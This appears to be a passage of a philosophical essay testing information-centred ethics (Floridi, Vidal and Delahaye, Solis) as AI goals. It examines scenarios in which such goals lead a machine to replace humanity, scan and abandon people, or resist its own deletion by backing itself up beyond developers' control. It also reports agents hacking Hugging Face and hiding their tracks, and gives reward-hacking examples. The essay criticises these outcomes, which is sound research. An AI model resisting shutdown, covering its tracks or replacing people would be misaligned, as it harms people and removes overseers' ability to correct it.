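Here A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows. Consider a robot in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If it uses each door equally often, H(S) is 2 bits. Its choice of door determines the room it ends up in, so H(S | A) is 0 and the robot scores 2 bits. If faulty wheels carried it through a random door whatever it did, both terms would be 2 bits and the score would be 0, so noise does not raise the score, as with Orseau's agent. But the score also falls to 0 if somebody locks three of the doors, so a robot with this goal has a reason to prevent that, even if the person is locking them to keep it out of a nursery.

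Kiefer does not propose to install this formula in a computer, because he thinks the physical machinery matters. A digital chip suppresses small random fluctuations so that its code runs exactly, while a living cell uses them. He concludes that programs on ordinary computers have no motives of their own, and he offers reward hacking as a symptom. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera shows no mess may switch off the camera instead of cleaning.

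People who clearly have motives also hack rewards. A student who cares about her marks may copy the answers, and a manager may rearrange the accounts to earn a bonus, because these are easier ways to get the reward. Kiefer's explanation may still be right about machines, but reward hacking alone gives little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that the reward was badly chosen.

The proposal would also be of little use to most developers even if it were true. It implies that a language model on standard chips can't share anyone's values, because it can't value anything. Machines built on other hardware might, but Kiefer grants that they could be self-interested. He suggests that people could shape these machines' values through design, culture or education, and that openness to change could be the core of moral agency. But openness to change does not determine which changes are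 good, and a fire, his own example of life in its most basic form, is also highly open to change.

Kiefer's use of entropy can be reconciled with Freitas's view that living beings should minimise it, because an organism keeps its own body in order by producing entropy in its surroundings. A goal of maximising or minimising entropy therefore gives a designer little guidance unless it specifies which entropy and under what constraints. Like Musk's proposal, Kiefer's rests on argument and not on experiments with agents.

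### After the archive has been read

The difference between rewarding learning and valuing structure is clearest when the learning is over. Suppose an agent finds a unique archive, reads all of it and keeps whatever it needs in memory. Somebody then asks whether to demolish the building.

| Goal | What raises the score | Reason to keep the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Failing to predict | None if it holds no more surprises |
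| Expected gain | Changing beliefs | None if there is nothing left to learn |
| Compression progress | Finding shorter descriptions | None unless it could help with later discoveries |
| Syntropy | Predicting other agents better | Only what it adds to understanding them |
| Organised complexity | Preserving and adding to deep structure | Yes, whoever has read it |

Only the last goal comes from an ethical theory, Vidal and Delahaye's, and it gives the answer most people would want. Floridi would also keep the archive, because it is an information object and demolishing it would impoverish the infosphere. The curious agents might even prefer demolition if they had never seen a building of that kind fall down. So an experiment that shows a curious agent behaving well or badly does not directly confirm or refute either ethical theory.

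One lesson that does carry over is that an agent will use an easy source of reward if it can find one. A machine that valued logical depth would have no reason to make the encrypted zeros, because a short program containing the key can produce them quickly, but it would have reason to make files of repeated hashes, because a computer can keep making them for as long as it has electricity. Burda and colleagues found the fault in their agents only after they put a television in the maze. Someone testing a machine built to protect deep structure would need to do the equivalent by putting a hash program within its reach and checking whether it still preserved the archive.

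## Ranking entities and adding up their value

A machine that passed this test would still have to weigh the archive against other things. Suppose the building catches fire, and the machine has time to save either the manuscripts or an unconscious night watchman. Almost everyone would want it to save the watchman. But for Floridi both are information objects, and for Vidal and Delahaye both have organised complexity. A machine built on either theory therefore needs to know how much each thing counts, and how to combine the value of several things into one judgement.

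### Floridi's degrees of dignity

Floridi begins with what he calls the ontological equality principle, under which everything has the same minimal, overridable right to exist and to develop in a way that suits its nature. On this principle alone, the watchman and the manuscripts start with equal rights.

In his 1999 paper, Floridi also ranks entities by dignity. He places responsible agents highest, and his examples are human beings, "full-AI robots", angels, gods and God. They deserve the most respect because only they can know the infosphere and improve it by consciously carrying out projects of their own. The watchman, unlike the manuscripts, is a responsible agent, so the machine should save him.

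Floridi's ranking was part of the theory from the start, not a response to later critics, but it does not follow from the equality principle. He says that IE allows a "more intuitive" scale because it does not give information the absolute value that life-centred theories give to life. But that would allow many scales, including ones based on age, rarity or size. He chooses ability because able agents can do the most for the infosphere. If the infosphere ought to flourish, this is a good reason to consider such agents useful, but not to think they have more worth in themselves. Passengers might give the last seat in a lifeboat to the only doctor because they will need her later, without believing that her life is worth more than anyone else's.

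Ability is also an odd ground for respect because it lets an agent do harm as well as good. In a reply to John Barker ten years later, Floridi instead based an entity's status on how much good it does for the infosphere. He puts God at the top and a harmful virus near the bottom, and remarks that people have both imitated God and been worse than a virus. A gifted tyrant would rank alongside a gifted doctor by ability, but below a spider by the good he does. A machine that had restored thousands of damaged manuscripts might rank above the watchman, who had only guarded them.

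Deciding whether a machine belongs in the highest rank, the "full-AI robots", requires knowing whether it consciously carries out its own projects. IE seemed convenient for AI systems because people could apply it without first solving the problem of consciousness. They can still do this when recognising the minimal moral claim that a machine shares with every file and pebble.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

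A newborn baby cannot know the infosphere or plan improvements to it. Floridi could reply that his scale refers to "potential capacities", which most babies have. But some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to plan such improvements, and by this criterion they have less dignity than their carers. Floridi also describes search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, though not responsible ones, because they save lives. If the measure is contribution, a dog that has saved several lives would rank above any newborn.

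Floridi clearly does not want these results. In the same 1999 paper, he praises patient-centred ethics for including newborn babies and people who are ill or disabled, whom he thinks older theories leave out. IE gives all of them some claim, but for the highest dignity it brings back almost the same requirement that he criticised in Kant. He also cannot appeal to what human beings can normally do, because he rejected that reply when he discussed Mary, the woman who has been brain-dead from birth.

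His later idea of an "ontic trust" treats such people better. In a legal trust, a donor gives up some property, and a trustee manages it for the good of the beneficiaries. Floridi compares the whole of reality to the property. A foetus is only a beneficiary. When she becomes a full moral agent, she is a trustee as well, and after her death she is only a donor. Someone who never becomes a full moral agent remains a beneficiary all her life, but beneficiaries of an ordinary trust are not inferior to its trustees. A trustee who took the property for herself because she understood investments better than the beneficiaries would be breaking her duty.

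On this model, greater ability brings greater duties but no greater claim. Floridi writes that people's responsibilities grow with their power over the world, so he could keep the trust and treat his scale as a ranking of responsibility. That would protect infants and disabled people, but it would remove IE's reason for saving the watchman before the manuscripts. He could still justify saving the watchman first by using another level of abstraction, which he allows for "more human-centred values". The decision would then rest on those values, which a developer would have to supply separately.

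### Five ways to combine depth

Floridi hopes to avoid some comparisons. He says that keeping one's dignity in a Nazi prison camp is neither better nor worse than giving a stranger a lift on a rainy day, since in each case the agent has done their best to improve the infosphere. This is a humane way to judge people in very different circumstances, though it does not help an agent with one boat choose between two flooded islands. Floridi accepts that comparing one agent's options in a single situation is a different problem, but his balance rule does not provide the amounts needed to solve it.

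Vidal and Delahaye do have a quantity, logical depth, which is roughly the running time of an object's shortest program. They imagine dividing the universe into components C₁, C₂, … Cₙ, such as people, countries or galaxies, and list five things that an agent could try to maximise:

- Global: the depth of everything taken together, LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ).
- Additive: the sum of the separate depths, LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ).
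- Egalitarian: the smallest of the depths.
- Elitist: the largest of the depths.
- Product: all the depths multiplied together, which they call "Nashian" after the mathematician John Nash.

The global and additive rules give different results when there are copies. A short program that produces one book can produce a second copy with hardly any extra work, so two identical books together have almost the same depth as one.

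Suppose that World A is a library with two identical copies of a long poem, each with a depth of 9 hours, and a pamphlet with a depth of 2. World B is a library with three different books, each with a depth of 6. For simplicity, suppose also that the depths of different books add up. (In reality, two books in the same language would share some of the computation behind them, so their joint depth would be smaller.)

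| Rule | World A: 9, 9 and 2 | World B: 6, 6 and 6 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 11 | 18 | B |
| Additive | 20 | 18 | A |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 6 | B |
| Elitist | 9 | 6 | A |
| Product | 162 | 216 | B |

Two machines could therefore agree on the depth of every book and still disagree about which library to save. Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between the rules, because they think there are arguments for each.

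Some of Vidal and Delahaye's descriptions of the rules are misleading. They say the additive rule emphasizes spreading complexity evenly, but the less even library wins under it. The easiest way to raise the additive total is to make copies. Replacing all three books in World B with copies of the poem would raise the total from 18 to 27, although the library would then contain only one work. Vidal and Delahaye point out that information, unlike oil, can be shared at almost no cost. That makes it easy to give everyone access to knowledge, but it also means a machine with an additive goal could keep raising its score by making copies.

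The product rule is described as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist rules, but it is closer to the egalitarian one. One more hour of depth in the pamphlet would raise World A's product by half, from 162 to 243, while one more hour in a copy of the poem would raise it by only a ninth, to 180. The rule also has trouble when the number of components changes. Adding a leaflet with a depth of half an hour halves the product if the machine measures depth in hours but multiplies it by 30 if it measures depth in minutes, so whether the leaflet makes the library better or worse would depend on the unit.

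### What counts as one component

All five rules assume that somebody has already divided the world into components, and that division can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose each library has two shelves, one with two books and one with a single book, and a machine compares shelves instead of books. In World B, the shelves have depths of 12 and 6. In World A, if the two copies share a shelf, that shelf has a depth of 9 and the pamphlet's shelf has a depth of 2. If one copy shares a shelf with the pamphlet instead, that shelf has a depth of 11 and the other copy's shelf has a depth of 9.

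| Rule | Better world, comparing books | Comparing shelves, copies together | Comparing shelves, copies apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | B | B | B |
| Additive | A | B | A |
| Egalitarian | B | B | A |
| Elitist | A | B | B |
| Product | B | B | A |

Four of the five rules give different results when the division changes, even if no book is written, lost or changed. Vidal and Delahaye give no principle for choosing a division. Their examples of components range from people to galaxies, and equality between people is a very different goal from equality between countries or planets. Only the global rule avoids this problem, because it measures everything together, but under that rule a copy adds almost nothing.

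### The value of copies

This is mostly sensible for books. Vidal and Delahaye say that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. In World A, burning one copy of the poem leaves the global total at 11 but reduces the additive total from 20 to 11.

They also give two reasons to keep copies even without the additive rule. Copies in many libraries let more people build on a work, and a computer often runs faster if it stores the same data in several places. A spare copy also guards against loss. Suppose each copy of the poem has a separate 10% chance of burning in the next century. With one copy, the expected surviving depth is 90% of 9, or 8.1. A second copy raises the chance that the poem survives to 99% and adds 0.81, while a third adds only about 0.08. The global rule can therefore support keeping a few copies and throwing away the rest.

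Vidal and Delahaye apply the same reasoning to animals. A member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a species with millions left, because nobody could recover the complexity lost if the endangered species died out. They mention Noah, who had to save at least one pair of each kind. Many conservationists set priorities in a similar way. But this reasoning values an animal for what it shares with the rest of its species, and it gives a rabbit in a crowded warren very little protection as an individual.

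This reasoning is much harder to accept when applied to people. Suppose a machine made an exact duplicate of a woman, and the duplicate woke up in the next room with all the woman's memories. At that moment, the duplicate would add almost nothing to the global depth, so killing her would count as a trivial loss, though most people would call it murder. Vidal and Delahaye can reply that real people are all different because of their genes, learning and experience. But the global rule would still count only what a person does not share with others, so the last speaker of a language would be worth more than someone who had led an ordinary life in a large town.

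### The genius and the average person

Vidal and Delahaye notice a related problem. Applied strictly, their ethics seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They reply that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties. They argue that equal rights are the solution most compatible with democracy and so with "global social efficiency".

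These reasons support equal treatment by a government, but they don't show that people are equal in value. A shop may charge all its customers the same delivery fee because working out each one's cost would be a nuisance, even though the costs differ. The argument also depends on other people finding out. If a machine had one dose of medicine, and nobody would ever know how it chose between a famous physicist and a bus driver, there would be no political difficulty to avoid. The efficiency of democracy is uncertain support too, because Vidal and Delahaye say that people ought to prefer totalitarian societies if those were better at preserving and creating complexity at every level, although they believe that democracies do better.

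Perhaps the genius does not have much greater depth. That depends on when a person's history begins, which is left unspecified. If it begins at birth, a woman of eighty has had four times as much history as a man of twenty, and a newborn has had almost none. If it begins with the origin of life, about four billion years ago, neither sixty extra years nor genius makes a noticeable difference. (Years are only a rough guide to the amount of computation.) The earlier start would make people nearly equal, but a mouse has just as long an ancestry, so it would be nearly equal to them too. Choosing a starting point that separates people from mice but not from one another would need some other justification, such as a prior belief in human equality.

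Solis runs into the same problem when he discusses fame. He observes that society seems to value some people more "empirically, if not ideologically", because a head of state or film star means something to more people and has a rarer position or talent. An ordinary person's death gets a notice in the local paper, while flags may fly at half-mast for a famous person. Solis describes this behaviour without recommending it, but he also says that an even greater good can come from combining complexity, meaning and rarity. A machine that took this as an instruction would rescue a film star before an ordinary person.

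### Solis's net-positive test

Logical depth is a running time, so it cannot be negative, and by this measure nothing makes the world worse just by existing. Smallpox would count as a small gain unless one also considered its effects on other things. Vidal and Delahaye consider such effects in their discussion of a murderer. As a human being he has organised complexity, so executing him would destroy something of value, but leaving him free would endanger other people and the working of society. They conclude that an agent must protect both the murderer and society, and consider more than one level at a time.

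Solis builds such effects into his main principle. Moral agents should preserve and improve deep informational artefacts and processes that are "net positive". He gives two signs that something fails this test:

- It harms other deep artefacts or processes intentionally or needlessly.
- It is a lesser complexity that does substantial harm to greater ones.

He says the harm rule explains why people try to save even dangerous higher animals, such as venomous snakes, but do not mourn the loss of smallpox, malaria or the bacterium that causes plague. Nobody could rebuild these organisms with any foreseeable technology, but the misery they cause outweighs their complexity. He does not apply the rule to objects in themselves, because an atomic bomb, for example, "just sits" there until somebody uses it.

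These verdicts are reasonable, but the rule needs a scale of complexity, and Solis rejects every scale proposed so far. He thinks few would deny that a human brain is more complex than a bacterium or an ant colony, but doubts that any measure could compare New York City with a temperate rainforest. The rule therefore gives a clear answer about smallpox, where the answer was already obvious. If people wanted to clear a rainforest to expand a city, a machine following the rule would have to determine which was less complex, and it could not. The rule might even count against humanity, because humanity harms the biosphere that contains it.

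Solis's explanation also relies more on the word "misery" than on complexity. Malaria is bad because it makes people ill and kills them, and it would still be bad if biologists discovered that the parasite was more complex than they had thought. The word "needlessly" poses a similar problem because someone has to decide which needs justify harm. Solis describes his theory as utilitarian and lists the factors Bentham and Mill wanted to weigh, including how certain, lasting and intense a good is and how much pain comes with it. He leaves a fuller method of calculation for later.

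### Whether every theory has the same problem

Vidal and Delahaye argue that these problems are not unique to their theory. Someone who wants to maximise happiness must also choose whether to help the unhappiest, raise the average or increase the total, and happiness is hard to measure too. Floridi makes the same defence more generally, saying that other theories probably share any substantial problems IE has.

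They are partly right. If the numbers in the two worlds stood for the happiness of three people instead of the depth of three books, the additive, egalitarian, elitist and product rules would still disagree. A utilitarian cannot settle that disagreement by measuring happiness more accurately.

However, the global total of 11 for World A would disappear. If two people are equally happy in exactly the same way, the second person's happiness is not redundant, because she is the one who enjoys it. Likewise, a doctor with two patients in identical agony has two people to treat. If value depends on structure instead, an agent must first decide whether copies count. Counting them would let a machine create value with a photocopier, but not counting them would make the duplicated woman worth almost nothing.

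Happiness is also already divided into units, because every feeling belongs to somebody. Some cases, such as an ant colony, may be puzzling, but grouping people differently does not change a utilitarian's total. A developer who valued structure would have to decide whether to count books, shelves or libraries, and no fact about the structure would make one of them the right unit.

The reason for caring about equality also doesn't apply here. People want to help the worst-off person because her life is going badly for her. Nothing is going badly for the pamphlet in World A, so it is hard to see why an agent should improve it first. Vidal and Delahaye include celestial bodies among their possible components, and a machine that applied the egalitarian rule to those would start with the simplest rock in space.

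Finally, a utilitarian can explain much of human equality within the theory, because equally bad pains count equally whoever has them. The explanation is incomplete, because a person who enjoyed everything far more than others did could claim more than an equal share. But a machine that cared about suffering would have no reason to discount the pain of a newborn baby or of a woman who will never learn to speak, while a machine that ranked them by depth or ability would need a separate instruction to treat them as equals.

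## Would these theories endorse outcomes people reject?

A machine that gave people no special protection might do things its designers would find appalling. We can check for this in advance by taking a theory's premises, adding a few facts about the situation, and working out what an agent far more capable than people would do. A bad result counts against the theory only if the premises really belong to it and its best defence fails. It also matters whether the theory requires the result or only permits it.

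### Replacing humanity

Suppose artificial systems can produce new mathematics, music and designs with far less energy than people need. Vidal and Delahaye tell agents to add to organised complexity and to support whatever adds to it. If complexity is the only basic value, an agent should give the energy to the machines. Zenil thinks a technological world could become much more complex than today's biosphere, and that humans "may become irrelevant" to an ethics of logical depth if something else produces depth more efficiently.

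One defence is that agents must also preserve existing complexity. Humanity took billions of years to develop and nobody could rebuild it, so a machine should keep people while it builds other things. But two of Vidal and Delahaye's remarks weaken this defence. When they discuss what to do with a murderer, they say that preserving complexity can matter less than adding to it. They also allow that losing an old structure is less serious if something else takes over its function. Their examples are instruments that better ones have replaced, such as vacuum-tube computers and Galileo's telescope. But if people matter for the complexity they contain and produce, a machine that writes better symphonies has taken over part of their function too. The agent would still have a reason to keep some people, much as Musk expects a curious AI to keep them because they are interesting, but it might need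 only a few thousand in a reserve.

IE can lead to the same outcome. Floridi judges the duty of any rational being by its contribution to the growth of the infosphere, and he ranks "full-AI robots" with human beings at the top. If robots could enrich the infosphere more than people could, an agent would have a reason to let them take over.

Floridi's best defence is that IE does not require agents to produce the best possible outcome. He objects that consequentialism is too demanding, because an agent could always have done something better. Under IE, any action that improves the infosphere is commendable, whatever the alternatives. An agent could therefore leave people in charge of a less rich infosphere without doing wrong. This defence comes from the theory itself, and it works against a duty to replace humanity, but it does not forbid an agent to replace humanity.

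The law against causing entropy gives people more protection, because killing them would break it, and Floridi holds that an evil act stays evil. But he later accepted that good can outweigh evil. A very capable agent also wouldn't need to kill anybody, because it could make life with machines so pleasant that people had fewer and fewer children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become fewer than eight after thirty generations.

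Floridi gives a moral claim to everything that could exist, which includes future robots as well as future generations of people. The claim of future generations therefore doesn't by itself rule this outcome out. Some people might accept such an ending if everyone had chosen freely, but it is much harder to accept if a machine arranged it.

Floridi could also appeal to human rights, which IE leaves to a separate account. A good account of those rights might well forbid a machine to bring about humanity's disappearance. But the protection would come from what we owe to people, and IE does not explain why we owe it. Vidal and Delahaye's assumption that all human lives have equal worth helps even less. It is about the worth of people relative to one another, not relative to machines, so an agent could treat everybody alike and still replace them all with machines.

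### Recording people and letting them die

A machine short of energy might prefer stored records to living people, who need food. Suppose it could scan a person in complete detail, down to every connection in the brain, and store the result. Floridi writes that "we are our information", and for Vidal and Delahaye a complete enough description would be about as deep as the person. Under their global rule, a copy adds almost nothing to the total, so once the scan exists, the living person adds little. The machine could scan everyone, let them die, and count this as a small loss.

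Vidal and Delahaye can reply that living people are worth more than a file in a vault because they go on creating and helping others to create. Many people do, but this protects them only as long as the same energy would not produce more complexity elsewhere, so a retired bus driver, for example, could not rely on it.

Floridi has a better reply. He regards copying private information as an injury in itself, so scanning people without their permission would wrong them before anyone had died. IE also describes a person as data and operations. The operations have stopped in a file that nobody runs, so something is lost when the person dies. But to decide how serious the loss is, the agent would need to know whether the operations matter more than the data, which again depends on a separate account of what a person is. Floridi also considers failing to prevent entropy, as in letting someone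 die, less blameworthy than causing it.

Not everybody would object to every version of this, because some people would expect to survive if a computer later ran their recording. The objection is clearest if nobody ever runs the recordings, because then the machine has kept a description of each person but nobody is alive to benefit.

### Saving an archive before a person

Floridi's degrees of dignity would favour saving a night watchman before the manuscripts he guards. Vidal and Delahaye would have to compare the watchman's depth with that of the manuscripts. They describe a human being's depth as "clearly very high", although nobody can measure it, so their theory would not necessarily put the manuscripts first. But a person shares a great deal of structure with other people, while the last library of a vanished civilisation may share little with anything. A machine working from estimates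 could easily put the library before the person. The assumption of equal human worth would not prevent this, because it doesn't compare people with books.

Zenil suggests a less dramatic example, that valuing depth may explain why people favour museums and space exploration over giving money to the poor. Governments do pay for museums while some of their citizens go hungry, so this preference has some precedent in human practice. But a minister defending the spending would probably say that museums cost little or that the public enjoys them. A machine that valued depth for its own sake might have to accept that the paintings matter more than the hungry citizens, which few ministers would say.

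Solis avoids the problem because artefacts have only instrumental value in his theory, while a person is a complex system with intrinsic value. The archive could come first if it held the only instructions for making a vaccine, but only for the sake of the people the vaccine would save. This defence is part of his theory and it works, but it does not extend to a conflict between people and an ecosystem, because he gives ecosystems intrinsic value too.

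### Removing people to protect the biosphere

Solis's net-positive test counts against a lesser complexity that does substantial harm to a greater one. He describes complex systems as layered, from subatomic particles through atoms, cells and species up to the biosphere, and cites Herbert Simon's proposal to measure complexity by the depth of this hierarchy. By that measure, humanity is less complex than the biosphere that contains it. People are also causing extinctions and warming the climate, and Solis remarks that the Earth managed well without us "and in many ways did better". On these premises, humanity seems to fail the test for the same reason malaria does.

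He clearly does not want this conclusion, since he writes that we should avoid even passively allowing the loss of a threatened native tribe. The best defence is that an agent who values complexity should stop the harm in whatever way destroys least. People, unlike malaria parasites, can change how they live, by burning less coal and leaving forests standing. This is a good answer that does not appeal to human rights.

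But the answer depends on how quickly people change. A machine might calculate that keeping a hundred million people under close supervision would preserve most of humanity's complexity and spare the biosphere most of the damage people cause. Solis's theory counts the deaths of the other billions as a loss, but he describes it as utilitarian, so a large enough gain could justify any loss. He could add that people deserve special protection because ethics needs moral agents, though this would protect them only until machines could be moral agents too.

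### Freezing society in perfect order

*Good*, the 2017 critique from Xi'an Jiaotong University, argues against Floridi that shutting out entropy completely would lead to stagnation and autocracy. In physics, a system has zero entropy when it has only one possible arrangement. The social equivalent would be a country that permitted each person only one job, one opinion and one timetable. The paper proposes instead that the good lies in a moderate tension between order and disorder.

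This objection mostly fails against Floridi, because a frozen society would break his law about enriching the infosphere. He also calls IE a "blue ethics", from "blueprint", to distinguish it from green theories that he thinks only conserve. The same reply applies to Zenil's objection. Zenil reads IE as a demand to minimise entropy and infers that it might save an older adult before a child, because the child has more years left to produce waste.

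A milder problem is that Floridi blames agents more for causing a loss of information than for failing to improve something. He says the best thing for the infosphere is improvement "without any loss of information". A machine that put avoiding blame first could run a city where people were allowed to build on empty land but never to demolish anything. *Good* would not help the machine much, because the paper gives no way to determine how much disorder is enough, so the machine would have to find out what kind of city the residents wanted.

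Vidal and Delahaye are more open to this objection, because they prefer democracies to totalitarian societies only as better sources of complexity. They may be right that democracies produce more complexity than human dictatorships, since a dictator cannot plan other people's discoveries. But a very capable machine might direct millions of artists and researchers more productively than they could direct themselves, and nothing in the theory would give those people's freedom any weight of its own.

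### Ignoring suffering that leaves structure intact

Imagine a surgeon who gives a patient one drug that paralyses her and another that will erase her memory of the operation, but nothing for the pain. He removes a tumour, she heals completely, and she never finds out. Almost everyone would say that he did something terrible to her. An agent that cared only about structure would have trouble explaining what was wrong, because she was in better order after the operation than before it.

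Vidal and Delahaye treat pleasure and pain as products of evolution that help organisms survive and reproduce. In their view, hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structure. They add that stress makes animals less fit to reproduce, and that happy people are better at building relationships. These are good reasons to prevent most pain, but they don't apply to the patient once the drugs have taken effect. Even if agony always leaves some trace in the brain, as a defender could insist, it would be bad on this view only because of that trace, and an hour of it might matter less than a small scar.

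Solis counts suffering, along with death and disease, as a failure of a complex system's key relationships, but suffering is often a sign that the system is functioning. Pain from a hot stove shows that the nerves are working, and people born unable to feel pain tend to injure themselves badly.

Floridi counts torture among the gravest evils and would surely condemn the surgeon. But he also holds that entropy is more fundamental than pain, so he needs to show that the operation degraded the patient. He could appeal to her rights, but they protect her from agony because agony is bad for her, whatever it does to her structure.

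Zenil accepts something like this. He would have people and machines estimate unnecessary pain and suffering when making immediate decisions, and keep logical depth as a broad guide for the long term. That would protect the patient, but only by adding a value that the theory of depth lacks. This case is a stronger objection to the theory than the replacement of humanity because it needs no future technology, and few people would change their minds about it on reflection.

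### A machine that treats its own deletion as a wrong

Floridi gives every information entity a "Spinozian" right to persist, named for Spinoza's view that each thing strives to continue existing. An AI system is an information entity, so it has this right. Under Floridi's first law, agents must prevent entropy, and under his principle of impartiality, they must make the same choice whether they are acting or being acted on. An AI system that ought to protect a unique database from deletion therefore ought to protect itself too.

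Almost any goal gives a machine a practical reason to stay switched on, since it cannot finish its task otherwise. Under IE, the machine also has a moral reason, because anyone who deletes it wrongs it, at least slightly.

The defence is that human safety should easily override such a small claim, and that a system with a backup would lose little anyway. But the machine could also do its duty by backing itself up on a computer that its developers don't control. Another problem is that the machine itself would decide whether its claim had been overridden. Developers most need to switch a system off when its judgement has gone wrong, and a system that overrated its own value to the infosphere would wrongly decide that its claim still held.

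Developers have begun to write rules that rule out this kind of weighing. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft that Microsoft published in September would forbid the company's models to resist correction or shutdown. It states that "People matter more than AI" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called the matter urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. The 37-page draft should guide Microsoft's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

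According to BNN Bloomberg, a model that followed the draft would also have to count any breach of the code as a failure. It could not excuse its resistance by citing the good it did afterwards, whereas Floridi's balance rule would allow that excuse.

A developer can adopt the rule about shutdown without Microsoft's view of moral status. BNN Bloomberg contrasts the draft with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, in which the company says it is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status. A developer could grant that an AI system has a small claim to persist and still forbid it to act on that claim, just as a person in quarantine has full human rights but may not break out. But the prohibition would have to come from outside IE, because Floridi regards IE's duties as binding on all agents everywhere.

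### Where the defences come from

The defences that come from the theories themselves tend to leave gaps, and those that could close the gaps rely on human values.

| Defence | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The law against causing entropy | Floridi's theory | Replacing people without killing them |
| The permanence of evil | Floridi's theory | Whether later good can outweigh it |
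| Human rights | A separate account of human beings | Why a machine should put them before richer structure |
| Equal human worth | Common belief and the needs of democracy | How people compare with machines or archives |
| Human acceptance of the framework | Zenil's condition on AI | Which people decide, and how much they foresee |

The last and broadest of these is Zenil's view that general AI, meaning AI with abilities as wide as a person's, should adopt only an ethical framework that humans are willing to adopt. This would block all seven outcomes if people foresaw them and refused the framework, but they might not foresee them. For example, someone could agree that everything deserves a little respect without realising that this gives a chatbot a reason to avoid deletion.

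People also disagree about what is acceptable. Zenil describes a study of crashes involving self-driving cars in which people in Western countries put saving the greatest number first, while people in Eastern countries showed little concern for numbers. He also doubts that popular opinion settles what is right, since democracies have sometimes chosen badly. His condition could therefore stop a machine from acting on a framework people rejected, but it works less well as a source of values, because people might accept a bad framework.

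He also suggests that AI should look for the intention behind a rule, which might help more. For example, a ban on driving cars through a park should not lead to the prosecution of a child with a toy car. If a machine asked why anybody would want to preserve organised complexity, it would find that people were thinking of forests, libraries and one another, and it would not store them all in a vault. However, it would have reached that answer by studying people rather than by measuring structure.

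### Whether human rejection is evidence

A defender of these theories can reply that people's disapproval does not prove a verdict wrong. Vidal and Delahaye picture moral concern as widening circles that start with the self, take in the family, the nation and humanity, and end with complexity of every kind. People resisted many of the earlier expansions. Most slave owners would have voted against abolition, and people asked whether something better should replace them are not impartial either. Zenil adds that nobody can refute an ethical framework from a neutral position, because every test of it assumes some other framework.

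This is a good reason not to treat horror as proof. But the earlier steps added moral patients without excluding existing ones. Abolition ended slave owners' power over other people but left the owners with the same claim to life as everyone else. Replacing humanity, or storing it in a vault, would leave existing patients with a claim too weak to protect them.

These theories also rely on human judgement whenever it supports them. Vidal and Delahaye appeal to values that all societies share, and Floridi ends his 1999 paper by asking only that IE help to account for "what we already intuit". If people's feelings about paintings and broken windscreens can support a theory, then their feelings about the patient on the operating table must be able to count against it. A defender could reject both kinds of evidence, but would then have little reason left to think that structure is good.

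Some reactions deserve more weight than others. Vidal and Delahaye observe that a reader may prefer an airport thriller to a prize-winning novel and still choose to save the last copy of the novel, so what people like is not always what they value. Similarly, a woman might dislike the thought of an Earth without people out of loyalty to her own species, and feel differently if she learned that the successors would be kind and happy. But it is hard to think of a fact about the patient's structure that would make her agony acceptable, so the rejection is stronger evidence in her case than in the case of gradual replacement.

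Even in the less certain cases, a developer has a reason to respect people's rejection of an outcome. Wrongly refusing replacement for a century would forgo some complexity that machines could have produced, whereas a machine that wrongly replaced people might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### The same problem in utilitarianism

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that only pleasure and freedom from pain are good in themselves, and that agents should produce as much of this good as they can. It has its own version of the replacement problem. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion people with an average happiness of 10, or a trillion digital minds with an average of 20. Total happiness would be 100 billion with the people and 20 trillion with the digital minds, which is 200 times as much. A utilitarian machine would count the suffering and lost happiness of the people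 against replacing them, but the gain would easily outweigh both.

Zenil raises the possibility of robots that feel only pleasure, which would make the exchange look even better. He also argues that the goal of minimising pain, taken to its conclusion, leads to human extinction. People who are never born feel no pain, so the surest way to prevent it is to stop having children.

Any theory that judges outcomes only by the total of one quantity could therefore endorse replacement, not just information-centred ethics. A utilitarian who wants to avoid it has to add a limit, as Vidal and Delahaye do. A utilitarian might also remove people for the sake of the biosphere if they caused animals enough misery, and might accept a frozen society if everyone in it were content.

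The other outcomes are different. A file in a vault feels nothing, so a utilitarian could not treat it as a substitute for a living person. An archive matters to a utilitarian only through the people it pleases or helps. The pain of the paralysed patient counts in full even if it leaves no trace, and a machine that feels nothing has no claim against deletion. (A machine that enjoyed its existence would have one.)

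The two approaches also differ over who may replace humanity. A utilitarian would have to find out whether digital minds felt anything before giving them the planet, because replacing people with machines that felt nothing would destroy all happiness. An agent that followed Vidal and Delahaye would not need to know whether the machines felt anything, as long as they kept producing deep structure.
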